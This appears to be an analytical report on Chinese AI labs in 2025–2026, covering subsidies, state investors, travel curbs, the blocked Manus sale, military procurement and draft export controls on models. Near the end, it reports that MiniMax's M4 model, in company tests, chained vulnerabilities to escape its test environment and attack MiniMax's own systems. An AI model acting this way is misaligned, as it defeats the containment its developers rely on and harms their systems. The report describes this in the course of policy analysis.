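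Qian found that private companies have dominated both the development of models and their use in public services since 2023. Among companies with state ties, the technology group Inspur had seven models, China Telecom five and China Mobile three. A few public institutes, such as the Shanghai AI laboratory, build general models, but most public bodies have built narrow ones. For example, Tongji University's civil engineers made CivilGPT, and a government information centre in Guangxi made a model for legal work between China and Southeast Asia.

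The public sector was also a cautious user. Qian counted five medical assistants at public hospitals and seven customer service assistants at state-controlled banks. These public services suggest that, until 2025, the state was not yet as dominant a customer for language models as the police had been for face recognition. Officials may use AI far more inside their own offices, where no filing is necessary.

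The percentage of Chinese AI companies that count as "state-owned" depends on how much state ownership the definition requires. Colonnelli and colleagues called a fund or investor government-owned if the state held any share of it, then checked their results with a threshold of 20%. Under the first rule, both DeepSeek and Moonshot became government-owned in 2026, but DeepSeek is still private under the second, with a state share well below 20%.

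Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for more than 80% of all models and deployments on the register, and the top three for more than 60%. These are rich places with good universities, and their local governments also pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million (about $715,000) in 2025. Dozens of cities in the five provinces offer one-off payments of 500,000 to 5 million yuan, and several local governments also hand out vouchers for computing power.

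This is a lot of money for a small company. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 to rent the computing power for training its M1 model, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A company with a modest product might well choose its city for such a reward, or file a model it otherwise would not have filed. Local officials then cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation. Qian warns that some filings may reflect little more than companies shopping around for subsidies.

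Hangzhou offers a larger subsidy of 50 million yuan for foundation models trained on at least 10 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Leading labs train on trillions of tokens, so this threshold is too low to distinguish a frontier model from a mediocre one. The register can't show what these subsidies achieved, because the cities that pay most already had the most engineers. But it shows local governments competing to attract developers, which is hard to reconcile with a single national plan.

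### Who pays for the leading labs

DeepSeek's two funding rounds of 2026 show how much a leading lab depends on state investors. Reports in early October put the second round at $12 billion to $15 billion (Peng 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). The final amount was slightly above that range. If the press reports of the state's share are right, the sums for the year are roughly as follows.

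| Round | Total | From state investors | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 51 billion yuan | 1 billion (2%) | 50 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | 105.5 billion yuan | 28 billion (27%) | 77 billion |
| Both | 156.5 billion yuan | 29 to 30 billion (19%) | 127 billion |

In the autumn, private investors alone put in more than the entire first round raised, so DeepSeek could apparently have raised a very large sum without the state. This isn't certain, because the presence of state companies may have made some private investors more willing to join, as it would have for the investors in the 2019 experiment.

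The second-round state investors' lack of votes may matter less than it seems. Limited partners in a Chinese fund also legally leave investment decisions to the manager, yet managers complained most about interference. A state telephone company that is both a shareholder and a possible supplier of computing power can make its wishes known without a vote. Liang can probably ignore such wishes more easily than most fund managers, since he has other willing investors.

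Purchases of shares in labs are also a small part of the money going into Chinese AI. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, expects capital spending on AI in China to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan. DeepSeek's state investors contributed an amount equal to about 3% of that. Rhodium estimates that China's buildout is only 15 to 20% the size of America's. State bodies may gain more influence over the labs by paying for data centres than by buying shares.

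MiniMax and Z.ai, the two labs listed in Hong Kong, can also raise money on the stock market. In July 2026 MiniMax set out to raise HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) by selling new shares and convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. Its share price was falling at the time, and early investors were becoming free to sell (Hsiao 2026, *MiniMax bets US$2 billion on AI infrastructure*). Before it listed, Z.ai had taken money from the funds of three cities, which are the kind of local investor that fund managers in the experiment did not mind.

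American politicians see much greater dependence on state money. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. According to its foreword, leading Chinese developers keep operating at heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute, while charging prices that American companies struggle to match. Annex B, about two pages long, covers state support for Chinese AI developers.

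All three forms of support exist, but it is harder to tell whether the labs could charge such low prices without them. Answering that requires knowing how much each supporter gave as well as who they were. At DeepSeek, about four fifths of the new money in 2026 came from other sources. Private investors also cover losses when they expect a company to dominate a market later.

The committees were better placed to investigate American users of Chinese models than the labs themselves. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies can explain why they chose Chinese models, but they have no special knowledge of how the labs are funded. On China, the committees also drew on public research, government agencies and classified briefings, but readers cannot check the briefings. The Republican chairmen want to restrict the use of Chinese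 models in the United States, so they have a reason to stress the state's role.

Even a complete list of state support would not show whether the support came before the success. State funds tend to buy into companies that are already doing well, so a lab's earlier success may be mistaken for a result of state money. DeepSeek released both V3 and R1 more than a year before it took money from any outside investor.

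## What is reported about security agencies, the military and AI labs

State bodies own only small stakes in the leading labs, but since early 2025 officials have reportedly begun to control where some of the labs' engineers travel and whose money the founders accept. Much of the evidence comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. In this table, "official" means that a Chinese state body announced or published the item, and "documented" means that the item is based on written records.

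| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to July 2026 | The army seeks systems that run Chinese labs' models | Documented (purchase notices that two US House committees cite) |
| February 2025 | Officials advise AI leaders to avoid the United States | Unnamed sources |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek limits staff travel, and Zhejiang province screens its would-be investors | Unnamed sources |
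| January 2026 | MOFCOM announces a review of Meta's purchase of Manus | Official |
| April 2026 | The NDRC orders the parties to cancel the purchase | Official |
| April 2026 | Agencies tell several labs to refuse American money unless they get clearance | Press report that gives no source |
| May 2026 | Some AI staff at private firms need approval to go abroad | Unnamed sources |
| June 2026 | New rules cover overseas investment and sending technical staff abroad | Official |
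| August 2026 | People linked to an army cyber unit visit Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), the latest of several visits | Undisclosed evidence from the House committees |
| September 2026 | The head of the MSS publishes a warning about AI | Official |
| September 2026 | Order No. 841 adds a ground for exit bans in technology cases | Official |

Beijing has been fairly open about blocking deals and writing rules. What it does to individual engineers is much harder to see.

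### Who needs permission to travel

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was essential. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), anyone who went had to report the plan beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. Officials feared that travellers would give away secrets and that the United States might use a detained executive as a bargaining chip. The Journal compared the second concern to Canada's detention of a Huawei executive at Washington's request.

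This was advice, not a formal ban. It came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, where most of the leading labs are based (GZERO Media, 2025). The Journal gave two examples of the advice's possible effect. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris, and the founder of another big AI startup cancelled a trip to the US in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. The second example is better evidence, because Liang rarely appears in public and might have declined anyway.

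By May 2026, government agencies had told a number of startup founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, according to *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by ThePrint. Some private-sector engineers had already been reporting their travel plans to the authorities, but they had not always had to wait for approval before leaving.

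Officials add people to the list based on how important they think each person is to the country, not only on rank or employer. A young engineer who knows how to keep a huge training run from failing could therefore be on it while a senior sales executive at the same company is not. This differs from the older system at state-owned enterprises, which routinely hold the passports of senior executives and Party officials.

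Bloomberg did not name the agency that keeps the list or grants the approvals. It asked the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for comment and got no reply, but the request doesn't show that the ministry runs the system. It is also unclear what happens to someone on the list who tries to leave without approval. Border officers can stop a traveller if a competent authority has imposed an exit ban, and the laws described earlier give officials several grounds for one. An employer could also enforce the rule by keeping the person's passport or threatening dismissal. Bloomberg did not report how many people are on the list or how often officials refuse a trip, so its reporting doesn't show how restrictive the rule is in practice.

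Reuters could not immediately verify the story, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg.

The limits could also drive talent away. Bloomberg pointed out that engineers with international ambitions may now go abroad earlier in their careers. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, according to Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*. Any such loss would be slow and hard to measure, because it would consist largely of students who never came home to join a Chinese lab.

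### What happened to the passports at DeepSeek

The best-known story about travel limits is that DeepSeek's staff had to give up their passports. Other outlets changed this anonymous report as they repeated it, which makes it a useful case for judging how far such reports can be trusted.

The story goes back to *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*, an article that The Information published on 14 March 2025. Citing three people familiar with the company, Osawa and Liu (2025) wrote that DeepSeek executives had forbidden some of the staff who develop its models to travel abroad freely. Two other people told them that the Zhejiang government was screening potential investors.

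Other outlets then reported it as follows.

- NDTV, citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees so that they could not leave without approval.
- The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* also mentioned the passports, but called it unclear whether the restrictions came from the company or the authorities.
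- The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* began by stating that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports. Two sentences later, High-Flyer had confiscated them.
- In May 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that top engineers at several firms had to hand their passports to their employers, and credited this to Bloomberg. Bloomberg may have published a longer version of its story, but the text that ThePrint carried mentions passports only at state-owned enterprises. The Next Web also dated the DeepSeek case to 2026, a year late.

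The phrase "national treasure" changed in a similar way. Osawa and Liu used it to describe the status DeepSeek had gained from its fame, whereas NDTV reported that Xi Jinping's administration had given the company that label.

The 2025 retellings count as one piece of evidence because they all depend on the same article. Its sources are probably reliable about the travel restriction, since someone close to the company could easily learn that researchers had lost the right to travel freely. They are probably much less reliable about who was behind it, because far fewer people would know whether Liang decided this himself or after a call from an official in Hangzhou. The retellings also disagree about who was behind it.

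The claim that DeepSeek collected employees' passports is more plausible because Chinese universities and state firms were already doing this, so it would not be unusual for a private company to do the same. DeepSeek also had business reasons to do it. The Decoder put DeepSeek's staff at about 130, and losing five or six key employees to a foreign rival could badly hurt a company of that size.

The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg independently reported that officials were worried about travel by the same sort of people. This makes the general picture more believable but does not confirm anything about DeepSeek's passports. DeepSeek's silence is very weak evidence, because a company in its position would have good reasons not to comment whether the story was true or false.

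DeepSeek very probably restricted travel by some of its researchers in early 2025, and High-Flyer probably held at least some of their passports. It is still unclear whether officials told the companies to do so. Osawa and Liu attributed the travel limits to company executives, so the claim that the government confiscated the passports goes beyond what they reported.

Who holds a researcher's passport matters a great deal as evidence of state control, because a company may keep it to protect its own secrets, without orders from the state. Either way, the effect on the researcher's travel is much the same.

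### Screening investors and refusing American money

The reporting is clearer about who screened DeepSeek's investors. Osawa and Liu's sources said provincial government officials vetted potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person. NDTV described this as the government having a direct role in deciding who can invest, which is a stronger claim. DeepSeek did not start raising outside money until a year later, and Liang may have been glad to have officials turn away some of the people who wanted to see him.

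According to The Information, DeepSeek was hoping for a valuation of more than $10 billion on 17 April 2026 and more than $20 billion five days later. Any remaining screening had evidently not deterred investors. The round set a record for a first fundraising round by a Chinese technology startup, and Fortune (2026) named Tencent, CATL and the national AI fund as backers. All three are Chinese, as one would expect if officials were vetting investors. But American rules have also restricted investment in Chinese AI companies since January 2025, so the list might have looked much the same without vetting.

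The NDRC and several other agencies went further that month, telling leading AI firms, including Moonshot, ByteDance and the Shanghai lab StepFun, to reject American capital in their coming funding rounds unless they had clearance, The Next Web reported. The Next Web gave no source, but Bloomberg also mentioned a move to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms. The instruction would be hard to apply strictly, because Chinese venture funds often manage money for American universities and pension funds. Moonshot took Chinese money in May, which is consistent with the reported guidance but doesn't prove that the guidance was the reason.

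### The Manus order

The case of Manus is much better documented. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports without step-by-step instructions. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company on 29 December for about $2 billion.

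MOFCOM announced on 8 January 2026 that it was assessing Meta's acquisition of Manus (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). On 27 April the NDRC office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited the acquisition and required the parties to cancel it (CGTN's *China blocks foreign acquisition of Manus, orders transaction cancellation* (2026)). The one-line announcement did not name Meta (ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). Under Chinese law such decisions are final, so the companies could not appeal.

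The order gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer them from its brief wording. The law firm O'Melveny noted that it refers to the Manus "project" instead of any particular company, and took this as a sign that officials were focusing on the Chinese business behind the Singapore company. The firm warned that a company with founders, core technology or research facilities linked to the mainland can still face Chinese review after moving abroad. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks the order was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021.

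Meta and Manus both complied. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June, Meta had cut off Manus's access to its data systems and told staff to phase out the product, while Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. In August, Manus announced that it would operate independently again, which China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called a rare unwinding of a prominent international technology deal. Manus also told some users that it would delete the data they had created since Meta bought the company. Peng reported that Manus had raised $500 million elsewhere by early October.

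An order from Beijing does not automatically bind a company in Singapore, but officials seem to have had leverage over the people who ran it. The Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two of the co-founders from leaving China during the investigation. Bloomberg repeated this and credited the newspaper, while Nusca stated it as fact, so a later outlet again presented a claim with more certainty than an earlier one. If the report is right, the travel limits reinforce the investment controls, because founders who cannot leave China are poorly placed to defy its regulators.

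The Manus case is the best proof among the episodes here that Beijing can overrule an AI company's owners, even after a sale has gone through. It is weak evidence for consolidation, because the state separated two companies that had combined, and Manus became independent again instead of passing to a ministry or a state-owned firm.

The NDRC stopped Manus only after the company had moved and found a buyer. The June 2026 rules apply earlier, because they cover overseas investment and sending technical staff abroad, which a Chinese startup would often have to do to become a foreign company. A founder who wanted to take the same route now might have to deal with Chinese regulators before sending any engineers to Singapore.

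### The MSS, the police and the cyberspace regulator

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, published an article in the CAC's journal in September 2026 listing six kinds of AI risk. The first was political. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes this as a fear of networks that can mass-produce convincing, varied and apparently human comments and so threaten the Party's rule.

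Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The other risks included espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, and the effects of AI on warfare. The ministry might want to know what Chinese labs are building because of these risks, but the warnings include nothing about how it finds out.

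Chen criticised "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an "international public good". This was a strange thing for a spy chief to write a month before MOFCOM proposed controls on exporting AI technology. MOFCOM also held talks with the labs in 2026. Chen's comments may have been aimed mostly at readers in developing countries, but they are a reason not to assume that the security ministry was the one pressing to keep Chinese models in China.

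The CAC has the best-documented access to the labs, through the filing reviews and inspections described earlier. The day after Chen's article appeared, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework, which treats loss of control over AI systems as a core risk. Martin notes that the framework is guidance and not law.

The clearest example of a permanent state representative is a director on the board of a ByteDance subsidiary. An investor partly owned by a CAC fund holds that seat through the golden share described earlier. Such a director can ask questions and read board papers, but would not normally work alongside the engineers.

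In August 2015, before most of the current labs existed, the Ministry of Public Security announced that it would place police officers in "network security offices" at major websites and internet firms so that they could respond faster to online crime. The announcement does not show whether a model developer such as DeepSeek, founded eight years later, has such an office.

The reports on travel do not establish whether intelligence officers work inside the labs. Bloomberg mentioned only government agencies, without naming the MSS or the police. Questioning executives when they return from abroad, as the Journal described, is a common counterintelligence practice, but a provincial technology office could do it too. A company with an MSS officer on its premises might well break the law by disclosing this, because the National Intelligence Law imposes a duty of secrecy.

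### What the army wants to buy

The People's Liberation Army leaves more public records than the MSS because it publishes some of its purchase notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several notices cited in the joint House report of November 2026 on Chinese open-weight models.

- In October 2024 the army wanted Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where it could adapt them for local use.
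- In January 2026 it wanted servers for a new command system, on which developers were to be able to work with Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May it asked for comments on a project to develop software and AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, all on an internal network with no internet connection.
- On 2 July it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records and assist doctors with clinical decisions.
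- On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment in which people practise on computer systems. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The last notice is the most worrying because there is some reason to think such training is not purely defensive. Martin recalls that leaked documents, which Recorded Future News reported on earlier in 2026, appeared to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries. But a purchase notice shows only what a buyer wanted, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek.

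The notices also don't show that the labs helped. All of these model families include open-weight models, which the Chinese army or its contractors can download and install without telling the developer or signing a contract. American companies do this too. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support, and that it has not paid or signed a commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer.

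As long as the labs publish good models, the military can get much of what it needs without their cooperation. If they stopped publishing, the military would have to ask the labs for access, and their ties would probably become closer.

### The visits to Zhipu

The committees' more serious claim is about Z.ai, which they call by its old name, Zhipu. The claim takes up at most a page, in Annex A of their report. According to IANS, the committees found that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the army's Cyberspace Force had visited the company's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company.

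American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgement based on credible, plausible information that is not corroborated enough for a higher rating. A congressional committee may use it more loosely. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

As with the DeepSeek passports, whoever noticed the visitors may have been able to identify them without knowing why they came. The report does not describe what they discussed. They might have come for a sales demonstration, to ask for technical help, to inspect the company's security or to plan something together. The visits seem fairly likely to have happened, but calling them a "channel" is a guess, though a reasonable one.

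A cyber unit would have an obvious interest in the company. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone could download that model, so if the visits were about hacking, the visitors presumably wanted something more, such as the engineers' help or a look at the next version.

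*Bloomberg: Zhipu-Gründer arbeiteten an KI-Projekt* (Seyfferth, 2026), a German summary of a Bloomberg story, reports that four of Zhipu's founders did research in an AI project partly funded by an institute with links to Chinese intelligence. The description of the institute comes from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Partial funding of a research project is a fairly weak tie, especially for a company with roots in a public university, where scientists take grants from many state bodies. But the funding makes it harder to describe Zhipu as a purely commercial firm that the army discovered by chance in 2026.

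The Cairo Review essay, which appeared before the House report, finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, and contrasts them with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon and American intelligence agencies use American labs' models, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. The House report does not really refute the essay's finding, since a handful of visits and some purchase notices fall well short of deep involvement.

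On the public evidence, American labs are clearly closer to their military than Chinese labs are to theirs, but some of that difference may arise because these relationships are harder to observe in China. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the dispute was public. A Chinese lab in a similar dispute with the army would be very unlikely to announce it, and one that was cooperating willingly would have even less reason to.

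## The 2026 export rules and the release of model weights

Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of Kimi and Qwen, so the Chinese army and anyone abroad can install the models without asking. For much of 2026 officials debated how far to let this continue. On 16 October MOFCOM and the science ministry partly settled the question with Announcement No. 48, which proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and told exporters to register at once. The notice is the best test so far of how state control affects openness, because it is public and outsiders can see which models the labs publish under it, but by early December the labs had worked under it for less than two months.

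### From the talks to the draft

Officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. In May, the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-tier scheme there, which Cheung and Wang (2026) describe in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

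- Basic and general-purpose open-source technology would need only a filing.
- Strategic and frontier open-source technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Core technology that bears on national security would in principle stay closed, or open only within strict limits.

An official journal of the court published a summary, which gave the scheme some standing but no legal force. The experts had mixed views on open weights. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried that nobody can recall published weights, but also described open weights as infrastructure that matters for China's sovereignty. A user who holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign company can switch it off. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, wants a list of models whose weights developers may not publish, such as those that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

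Reuters reported in July that MOFCOM had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Three unnamed people said the talks covered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, including unreleased ones. One of them said officials had also raised limits on who may fund AI startups and a plan to make leaking or stealing AI technology an offence under the national security law. Alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model was part of the background. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, saw a conflict between China's open-source strategy and the dangers of more advanced models.

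The October draft was much milder than this. It did not restrict foreigners' access to Chinese models over the internet and made open-source releases easy, and the notice included nothing about startup funding or new offences. Officials may never have meant to adopt the tougher ideas, or the companies may have talked them out of it. Two lawyers who joined the discussions told 玉渊谭天 that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns, and that officials had kept adjusting the technical limits since the first draft. 玉渊谭天 is a state outlet and has a reason to make the process sound consultative, but the account is believable because the labs had won similar concessions from the CAC in 2023.

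### What the draft would ban, license and leave alone

The ministries want to extend the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. MOFCOM gained a say over TikTok in 2020 by adding recommendation algorithms to this list while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell the app's American business. In July 2025 it added battery technologies, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets this move as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them. AI fits that pattern less well because China's best models still trail America's.

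MOFCOM's draft notice (商务部, 2026) covers 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would put 14 on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Ban | Models trained on "core" data and then offered as a service; high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; AI that writes and mutates malicious code |
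| Ordinary licence | Large models that meet any of three tests; models trained on "important" data; other capable agents; AI that helps find software flaws; AI chip design; high-speed links for big computing clusters |
| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; a Chinese company's own data centres abroad; making chips abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
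| No control | Access through apps, websites and APIs; small versions that run on a user's device; technology already public through open-source release or academic papers |

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send questions to a model that stays on the developer's servers. MOFCOM's controls apply when restricted technology itself moves from China to another country. A Brazilian company that pays to use a closed Alibaba model over the internet would therefore be outside the controls. Alibaba would need a licence to supply the same model to a Singapore bank to run on its own machines, if the model met one of the tests. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that this distinction could let Chinese developers keep growing abroad while Beijing watches the more sensitive transfers.

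The data rules apply to models of any size. They use the data classes in the Data Security Law, which leaves unclear what belongs in each. A company that trained a small medical model on hospital records could find out later that a ministry considers those records "important data".

The difference between the two kinds of licence is mostly time. Under China's regulations on technology trade, a company that wants to export restricted technology must get a letter of intent, which can take 30 working days, before it can negotiate in substance with the buyer. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence, which can take another 15. Nobody could publish a model competitively on that timetable. With an automatic licence, MOFCOM says, companies could in most cases export as soon as they declare. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the financial magazine Caixin, confirms that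 the automatic licence would cover future open-source releases.

Giving model weights an automatic licence is a strange way to prevent misuse, because a company can watch its API and cut off a customer who is attacking a bank, but it can do nothing about weights the customer has already downloaded. The rule makes more sense if officials mainly wanted to stop unpublished technology, or whole companies, from passing into foreign hands. 荣 (2026) says in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the Manus sale sped up the controls.

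In 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson gave misuse as a reason for the proposed rules, warning that criminals or hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against critical infrastructure. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating such code. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a general-purpose model that has learned to do this along with many harmless skills.

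### Which models count as large

Large-model technology would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions, according to 荣:

- training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank in the world's top ten.

Labs rarely publish their training compute, but outsiders can estimate it. For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives a simple formula:

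training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Only active parameters count. Most large Chinese models, like Wu Dao 2.0 before them, use only some of their parameters for each token, so a model can be enormous on disk but fairly cheap to train. Take one with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the limit. To reach it, the lab would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens or use more than five times as many active parameters. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the limit. Real totals for recent models are higher, because the formula leaves out the later stage in which models practise on problems, and that stage now takes a lot of computing power.

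The size test is much easier to meet because it counts every parameter. MiniMax's new model M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters, so it would need a licence even if its training took only 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A lab could avoid this test by stopping at 1.9 trillion, but a model that large might well be good enough to rank in the top ten anyway.

| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Position under the draft |
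|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Size | Weights already public, so no control |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Size | No control on the open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Size | Closed, so a transfer abroad would need a licence |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Weights already public, so no control |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.7 trillion | Size | Automatic licence for any weights not yet public |

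The ranking test is the hardest to plan for. A lab starting a training run can calculate the size and the compute, but the rank depends on what rivals release in the meantime and on which benchmarks officials choose. The ranking test also adjusts as the technology improves, while the fixed thresholds for size and compute will become outdated. MOFCOM says it will remove outdated technologies from the list.

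荣 gives a separate set of thresholds for agents, and an agent that met any one of them would again need a licence. It would qualify if it could, for example, split a job into at least 20 steps and complete 90% of them, coordinate 60 copies of itself working at once, or choose correctly among 200 outside tools 90% of the time. The full conditions include further accuracy scores. Twenty steps is not many for a programming agent, so this part of the draft could affect more companies than the part on large models.

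The large-model rule resembles the American framework of January 2025, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The framework used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and did not cover published weights. Cheung and Wang note that the Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. 玉渊谭天 contrasts the two rules on the grounds that the American one sorted countries by how far Washington trusted them. But the Chinese draft also favours some countries, promising easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July.

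### Registration and what came of it

Registration began on the day of the announcement and continues until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies to exports of the listed technologies, including any that were already under way.

1. It checks whether it is selling ownership of the technology to someone abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or passing to a foreign owner or controller. MOFCOM can also order registration in other cases.
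2. It enters its own details and the recipient's in MOFCOM's online system, with the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value.
3. It files a separate form for each transfer, unless several technologies are going to the same recipient at once.

The notice does not require companies to wait for approval. For now, the state sees what leaves the country, and companies would need its permission only under the final rules. Publishing weights probably counts as licensing technology for use abroad, although the form is poorly suited to it because anyone can receive the weights, usually for free.

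On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the account 玉渊谭天 wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, translated the post as saying that the companies had "obtained" the rights, which sounds like a permission that officials might have refused. The Chinese wording describes paperwork followed by publication. Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment, so the only source is the post itself, which was meant to calm the market.

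The post did not mention Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.3 in the same month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Z.ai may also have registered. Either way, three leading labs were able to publish weights or license models abroad around the time the rule appeared, which is hard to reconcile with Beijing having blocked such releases.

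Public comment ended on 15 November, and by early December MOFCOM had apparently not published a final catalogue. This is not unusually slow, since the battery revision took about six months from draft to final version.

### What the labs held back by December

The labs then began to restrict their own releases. On 8 December the state newspaper Global Times reported that several companies, including MiniMax and DeepSeek, had adopted tiered disclosure, which includes delaying the release of the weights of their best models (Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). The article did not give the length of the delays or name the models affected.

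MiniMax gave the most detail. It removed some capabilities from the public version of M4 and will provide them to a limited group of approved research institutions in China. In the company's tests, M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken. It found and fixed many serious flaws in widely used open-source software. It also combined vulnerabilities to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, after which the company strengthened its defences.

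DeepSeek published a risk policy in early December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, and sets stricter conditions for releasing the most advanced models. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly announced new restrictions too.

Liu Wei, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times that this was "not an abandonment of open sourcing" and that only frontier models faced stricter conditions. That seems fair for now, but frontier models made Chinese open weights important abroad, and a lab that stops releasing its best model becomes much less open.

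### State pressure, safety or profit

The restrictions came a few weeks after the announcement, but the timing is weak evidence that the announcement caused them. The models were also getting better at hacking, and several labs had new investors to satisfy, either of which could also explain the restrictions. What each company withheld, and from whom, is better evidence of the cause.

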